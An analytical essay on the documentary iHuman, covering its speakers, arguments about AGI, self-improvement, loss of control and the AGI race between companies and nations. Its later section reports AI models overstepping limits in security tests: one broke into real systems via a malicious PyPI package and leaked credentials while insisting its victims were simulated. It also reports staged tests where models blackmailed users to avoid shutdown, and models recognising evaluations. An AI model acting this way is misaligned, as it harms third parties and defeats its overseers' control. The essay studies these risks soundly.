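# Superintelligence and the AGI race in Tonje Hessen Schei's documentary iHuman

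## The film, the people in it and the terms they use

*iHuman* is a 2019 Norwegian documentary about artificial intelligence (AI), directed by Tonje Hessen Schei. It covers what companies, police forces and armies were already doing with AI, the power AI gives to companies and governments, and the prospect of a machine better than people at every task. Most of its 99 minutes are interviews with people who build AI, study it or report on its effects, broken up by a computer animation of a shape-shifting structure that represents an AI growing more independent.

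### Production and release

Jonathan Borge Lie produced the film for UpNorth Film, an Oslo company that Schei co-founded. The International Documentary Film Festival Amsterdam (IDFA) catalogue entry, *iHuman* (2019), lists Made in Copenhagen and Think-Film Impact Production as co-producers, and the public broadcasters NRK (Norway) and ARTE/ZDF (France and Germany) as partners. Public film funds and the EU's Creative Europe programme helped pay for the film, according to *iHUMAN*, a page by its international sales company, Cinephil.

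The film premiered in Amsterdam on 23 November 2019. Chicken & Egg Films' *Tonje Hessen Schei* mentions sold-out theatres and a panel with Edward Snowden, the former intelligence contractor who exposed US mass surveillance in 2013. Cinephil lists 22 festivals in 2019 and 2020 and says the film won Best Norwegian Documentary at one of them, HUMAN in Oslo. ROCO Films' *iHuman*, the American distributor's page, lists an Audience Award from HUMAN instead, so the exact prize is uncertain. Taylor (2020) noted in *iHuman (2019)* that British independent cinemas showed the film for eight weeks from 10 December 2020, while Apple TV's *iHuman* is dated 2021. There are also shorter cuts, with Cinephil listing a running time of 95 minutes and ROCO Films offering versions of 90 and 60 minutes.

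### From *Drone* to the AI laboratories

Schei was best known at the time for *Drone* (2014), a documentary about the CIA's secret drone war. It won both of Norway's main national awards for documentary, the Amanda and the Gullruten, according to the Norwegian Film Institute's *iHuman will have its World Premiere at IDFA*. In Airwars' *An interview with the makers of new drone documentary* (2014), Schei called drones "just the beginning of this new kind of warfare" and said that people could only guess at what was coming. *iHuman* returns to that subject in one long passage on Project Maven, the Pentagon programme for which Google taught software to pick out targets in drone footage, and another on weapons that would choose their own targets. Kempler's *iHuman Review* also connects the film to *Play Again*, Schei's earlier film on children and digital media.

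At the premiere, Schei said she had spent close to five years inside the AI industry, which would mean she began work within a few months of *Drone*'s release. She had access to the industry in the United States, Europe and China, according to Oslo Big Data Day's *Tonje Hessen Schei*. She shot more than 80 interviews, according to Mitchell (2019) in *Can AI help the film industry?*, so the finished film contains a small part of what people told her.

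Schei filmed her most prominent subject, Ilya Sutskever of OpenAI, between 2016 and 2019, before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Near the end of filming, the company's best-known language program was GPT-2, announced in February 2019. A news clip in *iHuman* about an OpenAI program that writes "coherent and credible stories" almost certainly refers to it. Sutskever's remarks about machines that outdo people are therefore forecasts, made when there was little public evidence for them.

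### The speakers

Most of the principal speakers fall into three groups. The table gives the position each of them held in 2019.

| Group | Speaker | Position in 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Builders of AI | Ilya Sutskever | Co-founder and chief scientist of OpenAI, San Francisco |
| | Jürgen Schmidhuber | Scientific director of IDSIA, an AI laboratory in Lugano, Switzerland |
| | Ben Goertzel | Head of SingularityNET, an online marketplace for AI programs; helped to popularise the term "artificial general intelligence" |
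| | Hao Li | Computer scientist at the University of Southern California and head of Pinscreen, a maker of lifelike digital faces |
| Those who warn about its future | Max Tegmark | Physicist at MIT and president of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from powerful technologies |
| | Stuart Russell | Computer scientist at Berkeley; published *Human Compatible*, a book on keeping AI under control, in October 2019 |
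| Critics of its present use | Kara Swisher | Technology journalist, co-founder of the news site Recode |
| | Philip Alston | Human rights lawyer and UN special rapporteur on extreme poverty |
| | Ben Wizner | Head of the speech, privacy and technology project at the American Civil Liberties Union; Snowden's lawyer |
| | Zeynep Tufekci | Sociologist at the University of North Carolina who studies social media and protest |

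The grouping is rough. Sutskever builds AI and also gives some of the darkest warnings in the film. Schmidhuber, whom IDFA presents as its voice of "tech optimism", is cheerful about a future in which people are no longer the most important thing. Business Doc Europe's *iHuman* (2019) calls Sutskever's employer "Elon Musk's OpenAI", which was out of date because Musk, who had helped to found it, left its board in 2018.

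Michal Kosinski, a psychologist at Stanford's business school, found that a computer with enough data on people's Facebook likes, card payments or browsing could predict their behaviour and private traits. In the film he shows that off-the-shelf facial recognition software can tell gay from straight people in photographs more accurately than human judges can. He calls this a warning, and terrible news for gay people in countries that persecute them. He also wonders about predicting from someone's face or language whether they will commit a crime. Cambridge Analytica, the political consultancy that used data harvested from millions of Facebook users, once claimed to have based its models on his work, and Kosinski sounds weary of taking the blame. He defends himself by saying that he only tests what is already possible, but concedes that a published warning about a method may "give some people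 new ideas".

### Who says what

The fullest public record of what is said in the film is a transcript on the website Scraps from the Loft. Piroddi introduces it with an essay in *iHuman (2019)*. The transcript doesn't name the speakers or separate interviews from news clips and corporate advertisements. A few words are missing and some are misheard. For example, the transcript has an arms race between "multiple kings" where Sutskever said "teams".

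Sutskever's lines can be checked against the Guardian's *Ilya* (2023), a short film made from Schei's interviews with him. Its transcript, *Ilya the AI scientist shaping the world*, contains many of the same sentences. In some other passages, the content shows who is speaking. For instance, only Schmidhuber could say that "our labs in Munich and in Switzerland" developed LSTM, a type of neural network that he and his student Sepp Hochreiter published in 1997.

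The other sources are reviews and festival reports, which need care. Taylor calls Sutskever a "psychographic specialist", which is closer to a description of Kosinski. Business Doc Europe quotes Kosinski as saying that polarisation and conflict are "driven by algorithms", but the nearest words in the transcript are the weaker "partially pushed by algorithms". The same article is more useful for identifying speakers. It confirms that Schmidhuber spoke of being "not a very human-centric person", and it attributes to Věra Jourová, then a European commissioner, the question of what the Nazi doctor Josef Mengele would have done with facial recognition. Several important passages, including the one on superintelligence, have no confirmed speaker.

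### Narrow AI, AGI and what might follow

The film defines intelligence in two ways. Its first line calls it "the ability to understand". Shortly afterwards a speaker calls it "simply the ability to accomplish goals", which is nearly identical to Tegmark's definition in his book *Life 3.0* (2017). The later arguments depend on this second definition. A machine could be very good at reaching goals without understanding or feeling anything, so people can warn about such a machine without having to show that it would be conscious.

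One of the speakers says that "the AI we have today is very narrow". Narrow AI does the particular task engineers trained it to do. The examples in the film include the program that chooses which posts a Facebook user sees first, the one that estimates how risky an insurance customer is, and the cameras that recognise passengers in Chinese airports. The airport system could not estimate insurance risk unless engineers retrained it on different data. Schmidhuber's LSTM was a more versatile design, since phone makers used it for both speech recognition and translation, but each use still needed its own training. Schmidhuber describes such products as "useful by-products on the way to the general goal".

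That goal is artificial general intelligence, or AGI. In *iHuman* the term means a machine able to take on "any job or any task that a human does, but only better". Other definitions set the bar lower, at human level. Kempler, for example, defines AGI as a machine able to learn any intellectual task that a human being can. The difference matters when a speaker says that AGI can "by definition" do every job better than people, and that anyone who expects some jobs to remain is betting against science. The first claim is true on the film's definition, but only because of how the speaker uses the word. A definition can't settle whether anybody can build such a system, or whether it would be cheap enough to replace people. The speakers also don't all use the same meaning. Another says that the "human-level thinking machine", which is a less demanding goal, may come in five years or in a hundred.

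To help viewers imagine AGI, one speaker asks them to picture their smartest friend, then a thousand friends just as smart, all running a thousand times faster than real time. Each friend would do a thousand days of thinking every day, or about 2.7 years, which the speaker rounds to three. Together they would do some 2,700 years' worth. Knox (2020), in *#LDF2020 Review — iHuman*, credits the idea to Sutskever but describes a machine "a thousand times as smart" as a human. In the film, the friends' advantage comes from their number and speed, not from greater intelligence.

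In the film, superintelligence, meaning intelligence far beyond any human's, is a consequence of AGI. An AGI that does every job better than people would also be better at programming AI. Further progress would then come mainly from AI, with each improved system better at making the next improvement. This process, known as recursive self-improvement, could leave human intelligence far behind. The speaker calls the result the last invention people would ever need to make, an idea that the British mathematician I. J. Good published in 1965.

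Schmidhuber wants a somewhat different mechanism, a system that can "learn to improve the learning algorithm itself". An ordinary learning program gets better at a task, such as recognising handwriting, by following a procedure that a person wrote. Schmidhuber's would also improve that procedure, then its way of improving the procedure, and so on, limited only by computability, meaning what any computer program can work out at all. In the first account the AI takes over the work of a human research team, while in Schmidhuber's a single program rewrites its own method of learning. Either would count as recursive self-improvement, but neither account includes an estimate of how large each gain would be or how quickly the next would follow.

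Sutskever is the one who uses the word "aligned". He expects people to create "completely autonomous beings with their own goals", much smarter than humans, and says it will be important that those goals "be aligned with our goals". Making an AI's goals match ours is now usually called alignment. Sutskever says OpenAI's part is to steer the "initial conditions" of such beings to improve the odds of a good future for humans. He does not say who "our" refers to, and an AI could share the goals of the company or government that owns it and still do great harm to everyone else.

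### The best thing or the worst

Near the beginning of the film, Tegmark frames its subject by saying that in the long run AI will be either "the best thing ever to happen to humanity" or the worst. 500 Days of Film also attributes this line to him, along with the remark that this is "the most important conversation of our time". The film presents cures for diseases, an answer to climate change and an end to poverty as the good outcomes, and a "brutal global dictatorship" with unprecedented surveillance, inequality and suffering as the bad one.

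That bad outcome is misuse, in which people dominate others with AI that works as intended. Loss of control is a separate danger, in which AI systems pursue their own goals and nobody can correct or stop them. Sutskever's talk of autonomous beings points to loss of control, but the opening lines do not distinguish the two dangers. They also leave out every outcome between the good and the bad one, such as a technology that makes most people richer and some governments more oppressive. Tegmark states this either-or view as a conviction and offers no argument for it at that point.

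According to 500 Days of Film, the film opens with the physicist Stephen Hawking's statement that success in creating AI would be the greatest event in human history, and that "it might also be the last". Hawking made this point in a 2014 newspaper article written with Tegmark, Russell and the physicist Frank Wilczek, where the sentence continued "unless we learn how to avoid the risks". Leaving out those words makes the statement much more fatalistic.

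Schei's own view was close to that of the AGI developers. She told Business Doc Europe that she truly believed AI would be "just as smart or smarter than us very soon", and that she did not consider the people in her film delusional. She knew that many disagreed. She cited the speed of recent progress and the growing supply of computing power and data, but gave no date. Her five years of close access provide some evidence of what leading developers sincerely believed. They are weaker evidence that the developers were right, since people who devote their careers to building AGI are more likely than their colleagues to think it possible. Sutskever mentions in the film that many experienced machine-learning experts had doubts about when, or whether, AGI would come, but none of the speakers in *iHuman* argues that it never will.

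## How AGI could escape human control, according to the film

Nobody in *iHuman* sets out the whole case for losing control of AGI. Sutskever makes most of it, Schmidhuber and several unidentified speakers supply the rest, and long passages on drones, policing and China separate the pieces. Put together, they form an argument with five premises:

1. Intelligence is information processing, so it can run on silicon as well as in a brain.
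2. Faster computers will make AGI possible soon.
3. AGI will improve itself until it is far beyond human intelligence.
4. It will have goals of its own.
5. Unless developers program the first AGIs correctly, selection will favour those that put their own survival first.

The first three premises concern how powerful AI could become, and the last two concern what it would do with that power. The argument depends on both parts because a powerful system would be a tool if it had no goals of its own, and people could easily switch off a weak system with bad goals.

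### From brains to data centres

In support of the first premise, a speaker says that it makes no difference whether "carbon atoms inside of cells and brains" or silicon atoms do the processing. The philosopher John Searle answered this kind of claim in 1980 by arguing that a program that simulates thinking need not understand anything, just as a computer simulation of a rainstorm leaves nobody wet. This is a serious objection if intelligence is the ability to understand, as the film first defines it. It is much weaker against the film's later definition, the ability to accomplish goals, because a program can really win a chess game whether or not it understands chess.

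A more practical doubt is how much computing a brain does. In *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research*, a November 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Sutskever himself said that human neurons might "do more compute than we think", which could make them harder to match. If so, the premise would still be true, but a silicon brain would cost more and take longer to build.

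The second premise concerns cost and time. In the film, Sutskever expects computers for AI to become "maybe 100,000 times faster" within "a small number of years". He describes the first AGIs as very large data centres full of specialised processors. The Norwegian paper Ny Tid took him to mean that the breakthrough depended simply on processor capacity.

Individual chips have fallen far short of that forecast. Sutskever told Patel that no experiment in the original paper on the transformer, the design behind today's language models, used more than 64 graphics processors from 2017. He guessed that two current processors could do the same work. That would be a 32-fold gain per chip in eight years. To reach a 100,000-fold gain, a developer would also need about 3,100 times as many chips, or 200,000 instead of 64. The largest AI sites hold hundreds of thousands, so the forecast looks much better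 for whole machines than for individual chips, although comparing a research experiment with a giant data centre makes the forecast look more accurate than it should.

Sutskever also expected the first AGIs to consume "like 10 million homes' worth of energy". He didn't say which country's homes he meant. Ten million American homes, each using around 10,500 kilowatt-hours of electricity a year, would average 12 gigawatts, while ten million typical European homes would average nearer 4 gigawatts.

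In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, an analysis for the research group Epoch AI, Cottier and Bye (2026) name SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee as the world's largest AI data centre. They estimate that Huawei's Horinger site in China has about 7% of its computing capacity, with up to 286 megawatts for AI computers. If both sites got the same computing from each watt, Colossus 2 would need about 4.1 gigawatts for its computers, or about a third of Sutskever's 12 gigawatts. The true figure should be lower, because Huawei's chips are less efficient than the Nvidia chips in Colossus 2. SpaceX has proposed a campus in Arizona that would draw up to 6 gigawatts, half of Sutskever's figure (Voltgrid News, *SpaceX Colossus 3 Named for 6 GW Cochise County Data Center*, 2026). A human brain runs on roughly 20 watts, so 12 gigawatts would power 600 million brains.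 If his estimate was right, the first AGIs would be extremely wasteful, and later ones could use far less power.

By 2025, Sutskever no longer thought that size was the main obstacle. He told Patel that making AI systems 100 times bigger would make a difference but not transform everything, because the models "generalize dramatically worse than people". He compared today's models to a student who practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours and becomes one of the best. Another student practises for only 100 hours and also does very well, and Sutskever said this student will probably have the better career. On this view, faster computers help, but someone still has to find out how people learn so much from so little practice.

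Sutskever has an interest in that conclusion because he now runs Safe Superintelligence, which has much less money for computers than its largest rivals and is betting on new ideas. He also predicted that the industry's current methods would "go some distance and then peter out". That had not happened by September 2026, when the nonprofit evaluator METR (2026) judged Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 "a substantial step above" the company's Fable 5.1 on verifiable tasks. A computer can check the answers to these tasks, which makes them the easiest kind to train for, so the result does not settle whether models have begun to learn as flexibly as people.

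The film's one specific timeline comes from Sutskever, who predicts "dramatically more intelligent systems in 10 or 15 years", with a "completely astronomical impact on society". Schei filmed him between 2016 and 2019, which puts the date between 2026 and 2034. The Guardian's 2023 short film keeps the prediction but leaves out the number of years. Dramatically more intelligent systems already exist. Their impact on society is not yet astronomical, and in 2025 Sutskever found it confusing that AI's economic impact lagged so far behind its test results.

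His newer forecast is easier to check. He told Patel that a system that learns as well as a human and then becomes superhuman was "5 to 20" years away, which means it would arrive between 2030 and 2045. Another speaker in *iHuman* says it "almost doesn't matter" whether human-level AI takes five years or a hundred, because either is soon in the history of humanity. But the difference matters a great deal to anyone trying to make the system safe, because a hundred years would give them twenty times as long to work on it.

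### Self-improvement at a thousand times the speed

The film best illustrates what AGI might do for AI research with the image of a thousand smart friends thinking a thousand times faster than people. In one day they would do 2,700 person-years of thinking, as much as a laboratory with 1,000 researchers would do in 2.7 years. If progress in AI depended only on thinking, such a group could redesign its own software almost at once.

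Research also involves waiting. Suppose a project takes 100 days, 90 spent thinking and 10 spent waiting for a computer to train a trial model. Thinking 1,000 times faster cuts the 90 days to about two hours, but the 10 days of waiting remain, so the project goes only ten times faster. The friends could run many projects side by side, but they would compete for the same computers. A tenfold speed-up would still be extraordinary, but it is far less than a thousandfold one, and the film gives no reason to expect one rather than the other.

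By 2026 evaluators could study self-improvement in real companies. METR thought it unlikely that Anthropic's Mythos 5.2 could fully automate AI research and development, though it was uncertain. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the company's mid-July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's own early-warning threshold for automated research. Outsiders can check little of this because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that the evaluators had found most informative from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), saying it could help other developers.

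An AI may not need to improve itself to become superintelligent. Patel described another route to Sutskever, in which copies of one model take different jobs throughout the economy and pool what they learn. People can't merge their minds like that. The combined model would know every profession and could be superintelligent in practice, even if it never improved its own learning algorithm. Sutskever replied that very rapid economic growth was possible, but that the world is big and much of it moves slowly. So the worry about power could remain even if the third premise is false.

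### Where the goals would come from

Sutskever is sure that people will be able to build AIs with their own goals, and Schmidhuber explains why they would want to. He shows a small robot that his group uses to study artificial curiosity, and compares it to a baby learning how gravity works by watching things topple. He argues that an AI has to be free to invent its own tasks, or "it's not going to become very smart". He admits that this freedom makes its behaviour hard to predict.

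An obvious alternative is to build systems that are very good at tasks people set but have no goals of their own. A chess program, for example, can play well without wanting to play. However, one of Sutskever's examples from 2025 suggests that ability and goals are harder to separate in the wider world. He had read about a man who lost all emotion after brain damage. The man stayed articulate and could solve small puzzles, but he took hours to choose his socks and made terrible financial decisions. Sutskever thinks emotions guide people as a value function guides an AI in training, by signalling along the way whether things are going well. An AI that has to act for weeks without supervision would need a similar signal. It could still use that signal to pursue somebody else's goal, so the example supports a weaker premise than the film's.

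The fifth premise is that if developers don't program the first AGIs correctly, natural selection will favour systems that "prioritize their own survival above all else", as Sutskever says in a line that Business Doc Europe also attributes to him. Natural selection works on things that copy themselves, when the copies vary, inherit traits and differ in how many further copies they leave. Software could meet all these conditions. At present, though, developers decide which models to copy and which to retire, much as breeders do with dogs, and a model that resisted being switched off would be a poor choice. Selection for survival would take over only once AIs controlled their own copying, and by then people would already have lost control. Sutskever's mechanism therefore explains how a loss of control could get worse, but not how it would begin.

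The premise has better support elsewhere. Stuart Russell, who also appears in *iHuman*, argues in *Human Compatible* that a robot told to fetch coffee has a reason to avoid being switched off, because it couldn't then fetch the coffee. The robot needs only a goal and enough intelligence to see what would prevent it, so the argument doesn't depend on evolution or a love of life. Human selection can also go wrong, because developers keep the models that behave well in tests, which would include any that behave well only in tests. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists among its limitations that models may recognise evaluations more often than the company believes.

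The phrase "program them correctly" is misleading because engineers don't write a model's goals. In the Guardian's film, Sutskever explains that a very simple rule repeatedly moves information from data into a model, until the model is so complex that "we don't really know exactly how it works". Engineers write that rule, but they can only try to shape the goals through training and then check them from the outside.

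### The highway and the animals

Sutskever compares what would happen if developers got this wrong to the way humans treat animals. Humans love animals, he says, but don't ask their permission before building a highway. He expects that to be the default relationship between people and AGIs that are "truly autonomous and operating on their own behalf". He thinks such an AGI would harm people because it had other things to do and was "too powerful" for them to stop, not because it hated them.

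He thinks the highway might be solar panels and data centres, which he considers "pretty likely" to cover the entire surface of the earth. Solar panels produce roughly 35 watts per square metre, averaged over day and night, so one of his 12-gigawatt AGIs would need about 340 square kilometres of them, the area of a large city. The world's land could hold enough panels for more than 400,000 such machines. Only a system, or a population of systems, with an unlimited need for computing power would need all of it.

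The comparison with road builders correctly shows that indifference is dangerous when one side has far more power. Engineers who drain a marsh can wipe out its frogs without any ill will. The comparison also counters the argument that machines have no reason to attack anyone because they have no emotions, since the road builders don't need hostile emotions to do harm either.

The analogy fails because frogs did not design road builders. They didn't choose what the builders would learn, test thousands of copies of them first or keep the means to switch them off. People can do all of this with AI, at least until an AI can prevent it. But being the designer helps only if the designer can pass on what matters, and Sutskever finds it "really mysterious" how evolution did this. Evolution gave people a reliable concern for their standing with others, which is far more abstract than a liking for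 a smell, and he told Patel that he knew of no good explanation for how.

Many countries do require developers to study how a new road will affect wildlife, and engineers build bridges and tunnels for animals to cross. In 2025 Sutskever was more hopeful than he is in the film. He said people feel some empathy for animals, perhaps because the brain uses the same circuits to understand others as to understand itself. He proposed building AI that cares about all sentient life, which he thought might be easier than making it care about humans alone, since the AI would be sentient too. Patel objected that nearly all sentient beings might eventually be AIs, perhaps quadrillions of them. An AI that weighed everyone's interests equally could then justify overriding humans, as people override animals when they build a highway. Sutskever conceded that caring about sentient life might not be the best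 criterion, and said it would help to cap the power of the most powerful systems.

### Schmidhuber's stepping stone

Schmidhuber calls himself "a little stepping stone in the evolution of the Universe towards higher complexity". He says humanity is setting the stage for something that will go where people can't follow and transform the reachable universe, and he finds "beauty and awe" in this. Sutskever also expects AI to outgrow people, remarking that the future will be good for the AIs "regardless" and that it "would be nice if it would be good for humans as well". He wants to make sure that people still do well, while Schmidhuber accepts an outcome in which they may not matter.

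Schmidhuber's calm has some merit, since parents often hope their children will surpass them and no species lasts forever. But greater complexity doesn't necessarily bring greater value. By the film's definition, a machine can be intelligent without feeling anything, and a universe full of complicated machinery that felt nothing would be a poor successor to one with people in it. His view would be more attractive if he gave a reason to think that our successors would be conscious or care about anything worthwhile. He is also speaking for billions of people who haven't agreed to be stepping stones.

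In the transcript that Piroddi introduces, this passage directly follows a question about whether much responsibility weighs on the speaker's shoulders. The speaker answers "Not really" and says that Einstein's parents "somehow made him" but could not predict how he would change the world, so nobody can hold them responsible for it.

Unlike Einstein's parents, though, Schmidhuber designs how his creations learn and imagines mass-producing them. In another scene, he describes teaching a robot to assemble a smartphone, after which "we make a million copies, and sell it". Being unable to predict what his systems will do doesn't excuse him either. Most people would expect more caution from a biologist who releases a new species into the wild because the biologist can't foresee exactly what it will do.

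### Break-ins during tests

When Schei made *iHuman*, all this was speculation about systems that did not exist. In September 2026 Anthropic published *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, which describes four cases in which its Claude models broke into real computer systems. All four happened during security exercises in which a model had to retrieve a hidden piece of data from a fictional target. The models were told they had no internet access, but a set-up error had left them connected.

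Claude Mythos 5 went furthest. It tried to get an email account, which required a phone number, so it looked for cryptocurrency to buy the number. When that failed, it used a free email service, opened an account on PyPI, the public library from which most Python software is installed, and uploaded a malicious package. Fifteen systems installed the package, and the model then used credentials leaked from one of them to enter a real security company's database.

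Throughout, Mythos 5 wrote in its reasoning that it was in a simulation. Anthropic at first accepted this as an honest mistake but later changed its mind. Its researchers reran the episode from various points, changing the evidence the model saw. Clearer evidence that the systems were real had little effect on what the model did, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic concluded that the model's reasoning was biased towards continuing its task, and that the model was reckless about harm to others.

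This is close to the indifference in Sutskever's comparison, because the owners of those fifteen systems were in the way, like the animals. But the comparison fits badly in one respect. Mythos 5 kept finding reasons to believe that its victims were imaginary, which a road builder has no need to believe about the animals. The other models were also more responsive than an indifferent machine would be. When researchers added clues that Claude Opus 4.7 had no permission to attack its target, it went ahead much less often. An internal research model stopped its attack as soon as it realised that the target was real, although it carried on in most reruns.

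The incidents do not support the premise about survival. Anthropic found no goals beyond the assigned exercise, no attempt to hide anything and no cooperation between models. In some cases the models tried to stop the task. The harm came from how they pursued a goal people had given them, so an AI may not need "its own goals" to be dangerous. There were also cases beyond these four. When the UK's AI Security Institute tested Mythos 5, the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people or organisations in nine of 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

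Staged experiments provide some evidence of survival-seeking in AI models. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) recalls tests from the previous year in which models from several companies would blackmail a user to avoid being shut down. The researchers had written the scenarios to see whether a model would do this. The results show that it can happen, but they provide little evidence about how often it would happen in ordinary use or whether the models valued survival for its own sake.

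Anthropic nevertheless judged the risk of catastrophic harm from its models' misalignment to be low as of July 2026. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, assessed that claim for METR, using only the company's internal version of the report. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because the models weren't yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They gave much less credit to safeguards or alignment training, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". If they are correct, the main protection in 2026 was the models' limited capability, which every company building them was working to increase.

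## The race between companies and between nations

*iHuman* presents three different contests together. Technology companies compete for profit and the data that produces it. States compete for military and economic power. A few teams compete to build AGI first, and only their contest is strictly an AGI race.

In the AGI race as Sutskever imagines it, there is a finishing line, and the first team to cross it may determine what happens to everyone else. In other races, several companies can win at once, as Google and Facebook did when both grew rich from advertising, and states can regain a lead they have lost.

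The contests reinforce each other. One speaker says that the Chinese government "raised a flag" over AI and that companies then invested in it, and Google's work on Project Maven tied an advertising business to the Pentagon. Still, evidence about one contest can be poor evidence about another. Chinese companies' success at recognising faces in airports shows that they had plenty of data and willing customers, not that they were close to AGI. The remedies also differ. A privacy law could limit what companies collect without slowing an army, and a ban on autonomous weapons would not affect the AGI race.

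Schei told Business Doc Europe that the power in AI lay with "a very few, very young, extremely rich white men", who were then part of a race between nations such as the US and China. She said ethics and human benefit were not the main priority in that race, and she worried that programmers who had spent most of their lives at a screen had a narrow view of the world. Her description fits Silicon Valley better than her own cast, since Schmidhuber was 56 at the premiere and several of the developers she filmed were Chinese. Narrow experience may well explain which harms developers overlook, but not why they race, because a team from any background will hurry if it is afraid of losing.

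### Sutskever's case for building AGI together

Sutskever argues that teams racing to build AGI first have less time to make sure that it "will care deeply for humans". An AGI that doesn't care might treat people the way road builders treat animals. He also calls AGI development an avalanche and an "unstoppable force", so he doesn't expect the teams to give up. He concludes that several countries should build AGI together. As partners, they would not have to race and could take the time they needed.

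If the avalanche of AGI development were literally unstoppable, cooperation could not slow it. Sutskever's argument works better if he means that somebody will build AGI, but people can still decide how many teams try and how fast they go.

A bigger difficulty is that the problem is rivalry between teams, but the proposed solution is cooperation between countries. In late 2026 the strongest public models come from three American companies, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. An agreement between the US and China would not end the race between them unless the US government also merged or restrained them. Sutskever himself added another team when he left OpenAI in 2024 to start a competitor. A single international project would also have no rival to keep it in check, which should trouble Sutskever, since he thinks AI could create "infinitely stable dictatorships".

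### A simple model of the race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) put the argument into mathematical form six years before the film. In its model, *n* teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team's skill is a random number between 0 and µ. Each team also chooses a level of safety, *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest value of skill minus safety finishes first. Its AI succeeds with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

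Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is the team's enmity. A team with an enmity of 0 doesn't mind who wins, while one with an enmity of 1 thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose nobody knows how skilled any team is, including their own. Each of the *n* teams then has a 1/*n* chance of winning. If one team cuts its safety by a tiny ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ. Winning is better than losing to an equally careful rival by *s* × *e*, so the expected gain is ε*se*/µ. The cut also adds ε/*n* to the risk of disaster, from cases where the team would have won anyway. The teams stop cutting when the gain equals this added risk, at *s* = µ/(*en*). If µ is at least *en*, they take every precaution.

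With µ = 1, two completely hostile teams would choose a safety level of one half, giving a 50% chance of disaster. With five such teams, the chance would rise to 80%. The next table shows the results of Armstrong and colleagues' formulas when skill matters twice as much (µ = 2).

| Teams | Enmity | Risk if nobody knows any team's skill | Risk if each team knows only its own | Risk if everyone knows every team's |
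|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| 5 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

Less hostility makes all of these cases safer, and having fewer teams usually does too, which supports Sutskever's call for cooperation. More information can increase the risk, because a team that knows it is weak will gamble to make up for it, and a leader that can see a rival close behind will cut safety to stay in front. Extra teams reduce the risk when teams know only their own skill and skill matters a great deal, because only weak teams gamble and a weak team rarely beats a large field.

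These results depend on the assumption that precautions always slow a team down. A commenter in *AI arms race*, a discussion of the model on the forum LessWrong, objected that teams may need some safety for their AI to be effective in the real world. This is true of ordinary reliability, since few customers want a program that ignores instructions, but less clearly true of precautions against a rare catastrophe, because customers might never notice those precautions.

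The model also assumes that only the first AI counts. If a second team could catch up within months and share the benefits, teams would gain less from coming first and from cutting corners. Nobody has measured µ or *e* for real companies, so the percentages illustrate how the incentives work and are not forecasts.

### China's plan and the $150 billion

Most of *iHuman*'s case for a race between nations comes from one speaker, who says China expects AI to help it overtake the US economy and "leapfrog" the US military. The speaker describes a "very simple" Chinese plan with three dates, backed by at least $150 billion in investments, and concludes that "this is definitely a race".

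The speaker is probably Robert Work, a former US deputy secretary of defence who appears in the film. WestExec, a consultancy, quotes Work elsewhere as saying that Russia and China had both concluded that "the way to leapfrog the US is with AI". He also discussed China's economic ambitions in the *AI Task Force Press Briefing* (2018), held by the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank.

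China's State Council issued the plan in July 2017. DigiChina's *Full Translation* (2017) lets readers compare the speaker's three dates with the official goals.

| Year | Goal according to the speaker | Goal in the Chinese plan |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | Catch up with the United States | AI "in step with globally advanced levels" |
| 2025 | Surpass the United States | "Some technologies and applications" at a world-leading level |
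| 2030 | Lead the world in AI and autonomous technologies | Become "the world's primary AI innovation center" |

The speaker describes the plan's goals for 2020 and 2030 fairly accurately but badly overstates the one for 2025. China's actual goal was to be among the best in some technologies, which is much easier than surpassing the United States in all of them. China could reasonably claim to have met its own goal, since Chinese companies make the best open-weight models (those anyone can download and run) of late 2026, but it hasn't met the one the speaker describes. Caixin Global's headline *China Outlines Ambitions to Become World Leader in AI by 2025* (2017) contains the same mistake.

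The $150 billion figure is a more serious error, because it was the Chinese government's target for the core AI industry's annual sales, not a promised investment. The plan aimed for China's core AI industry to exceed 1 trillion yuan by 2030, which CNAS's *China's AI Agenda Advances* (2018) converts to about $150 billion. Caixin Global describes that sum as the industry's annual revenue, and the Future of Humanity Institute's *Deciphering China's AI Dream* describes the plan's corresponding target for 2020 as gross output.

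Others in Washington made the same mistake. At the 2018 briefing, Work's colleague Amir Husain, who ran an AI company, warned that China was spending "$150 billion a year" while the US government spent about $1.2 billion. In *Chinese Public AI R&D Spending*, Acharya and Arnold (2019) estimated the real figure for 2018 by working out what share of China's published science budget went to AI. They put civilian research at $1.7 billion to $5.7 billion and military research at no more than about $2.7 billion. Their data were patchy and they had only low to moderate confidence in the estimate, but Husain's number is about 18 times their combined upper estimates. They thought the two governments probably spent similar amounts.

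### Who is ahead

After watching *iHuman*, Kempler thought China would be the big winner and America the big loser, and found it hard to see how anyone who had watched it could believe otherwise. By late 2026 China was far behind in computing power. Huawei's Horinger site has the equivalent of 81,000 Nvidia H100 chips, about 7% of the capacity of Colossus 2, according to Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026), which projects 141,000 by early 2028. Cottier and Bye expect the site to remain far behind Colossus 2 until at least then.

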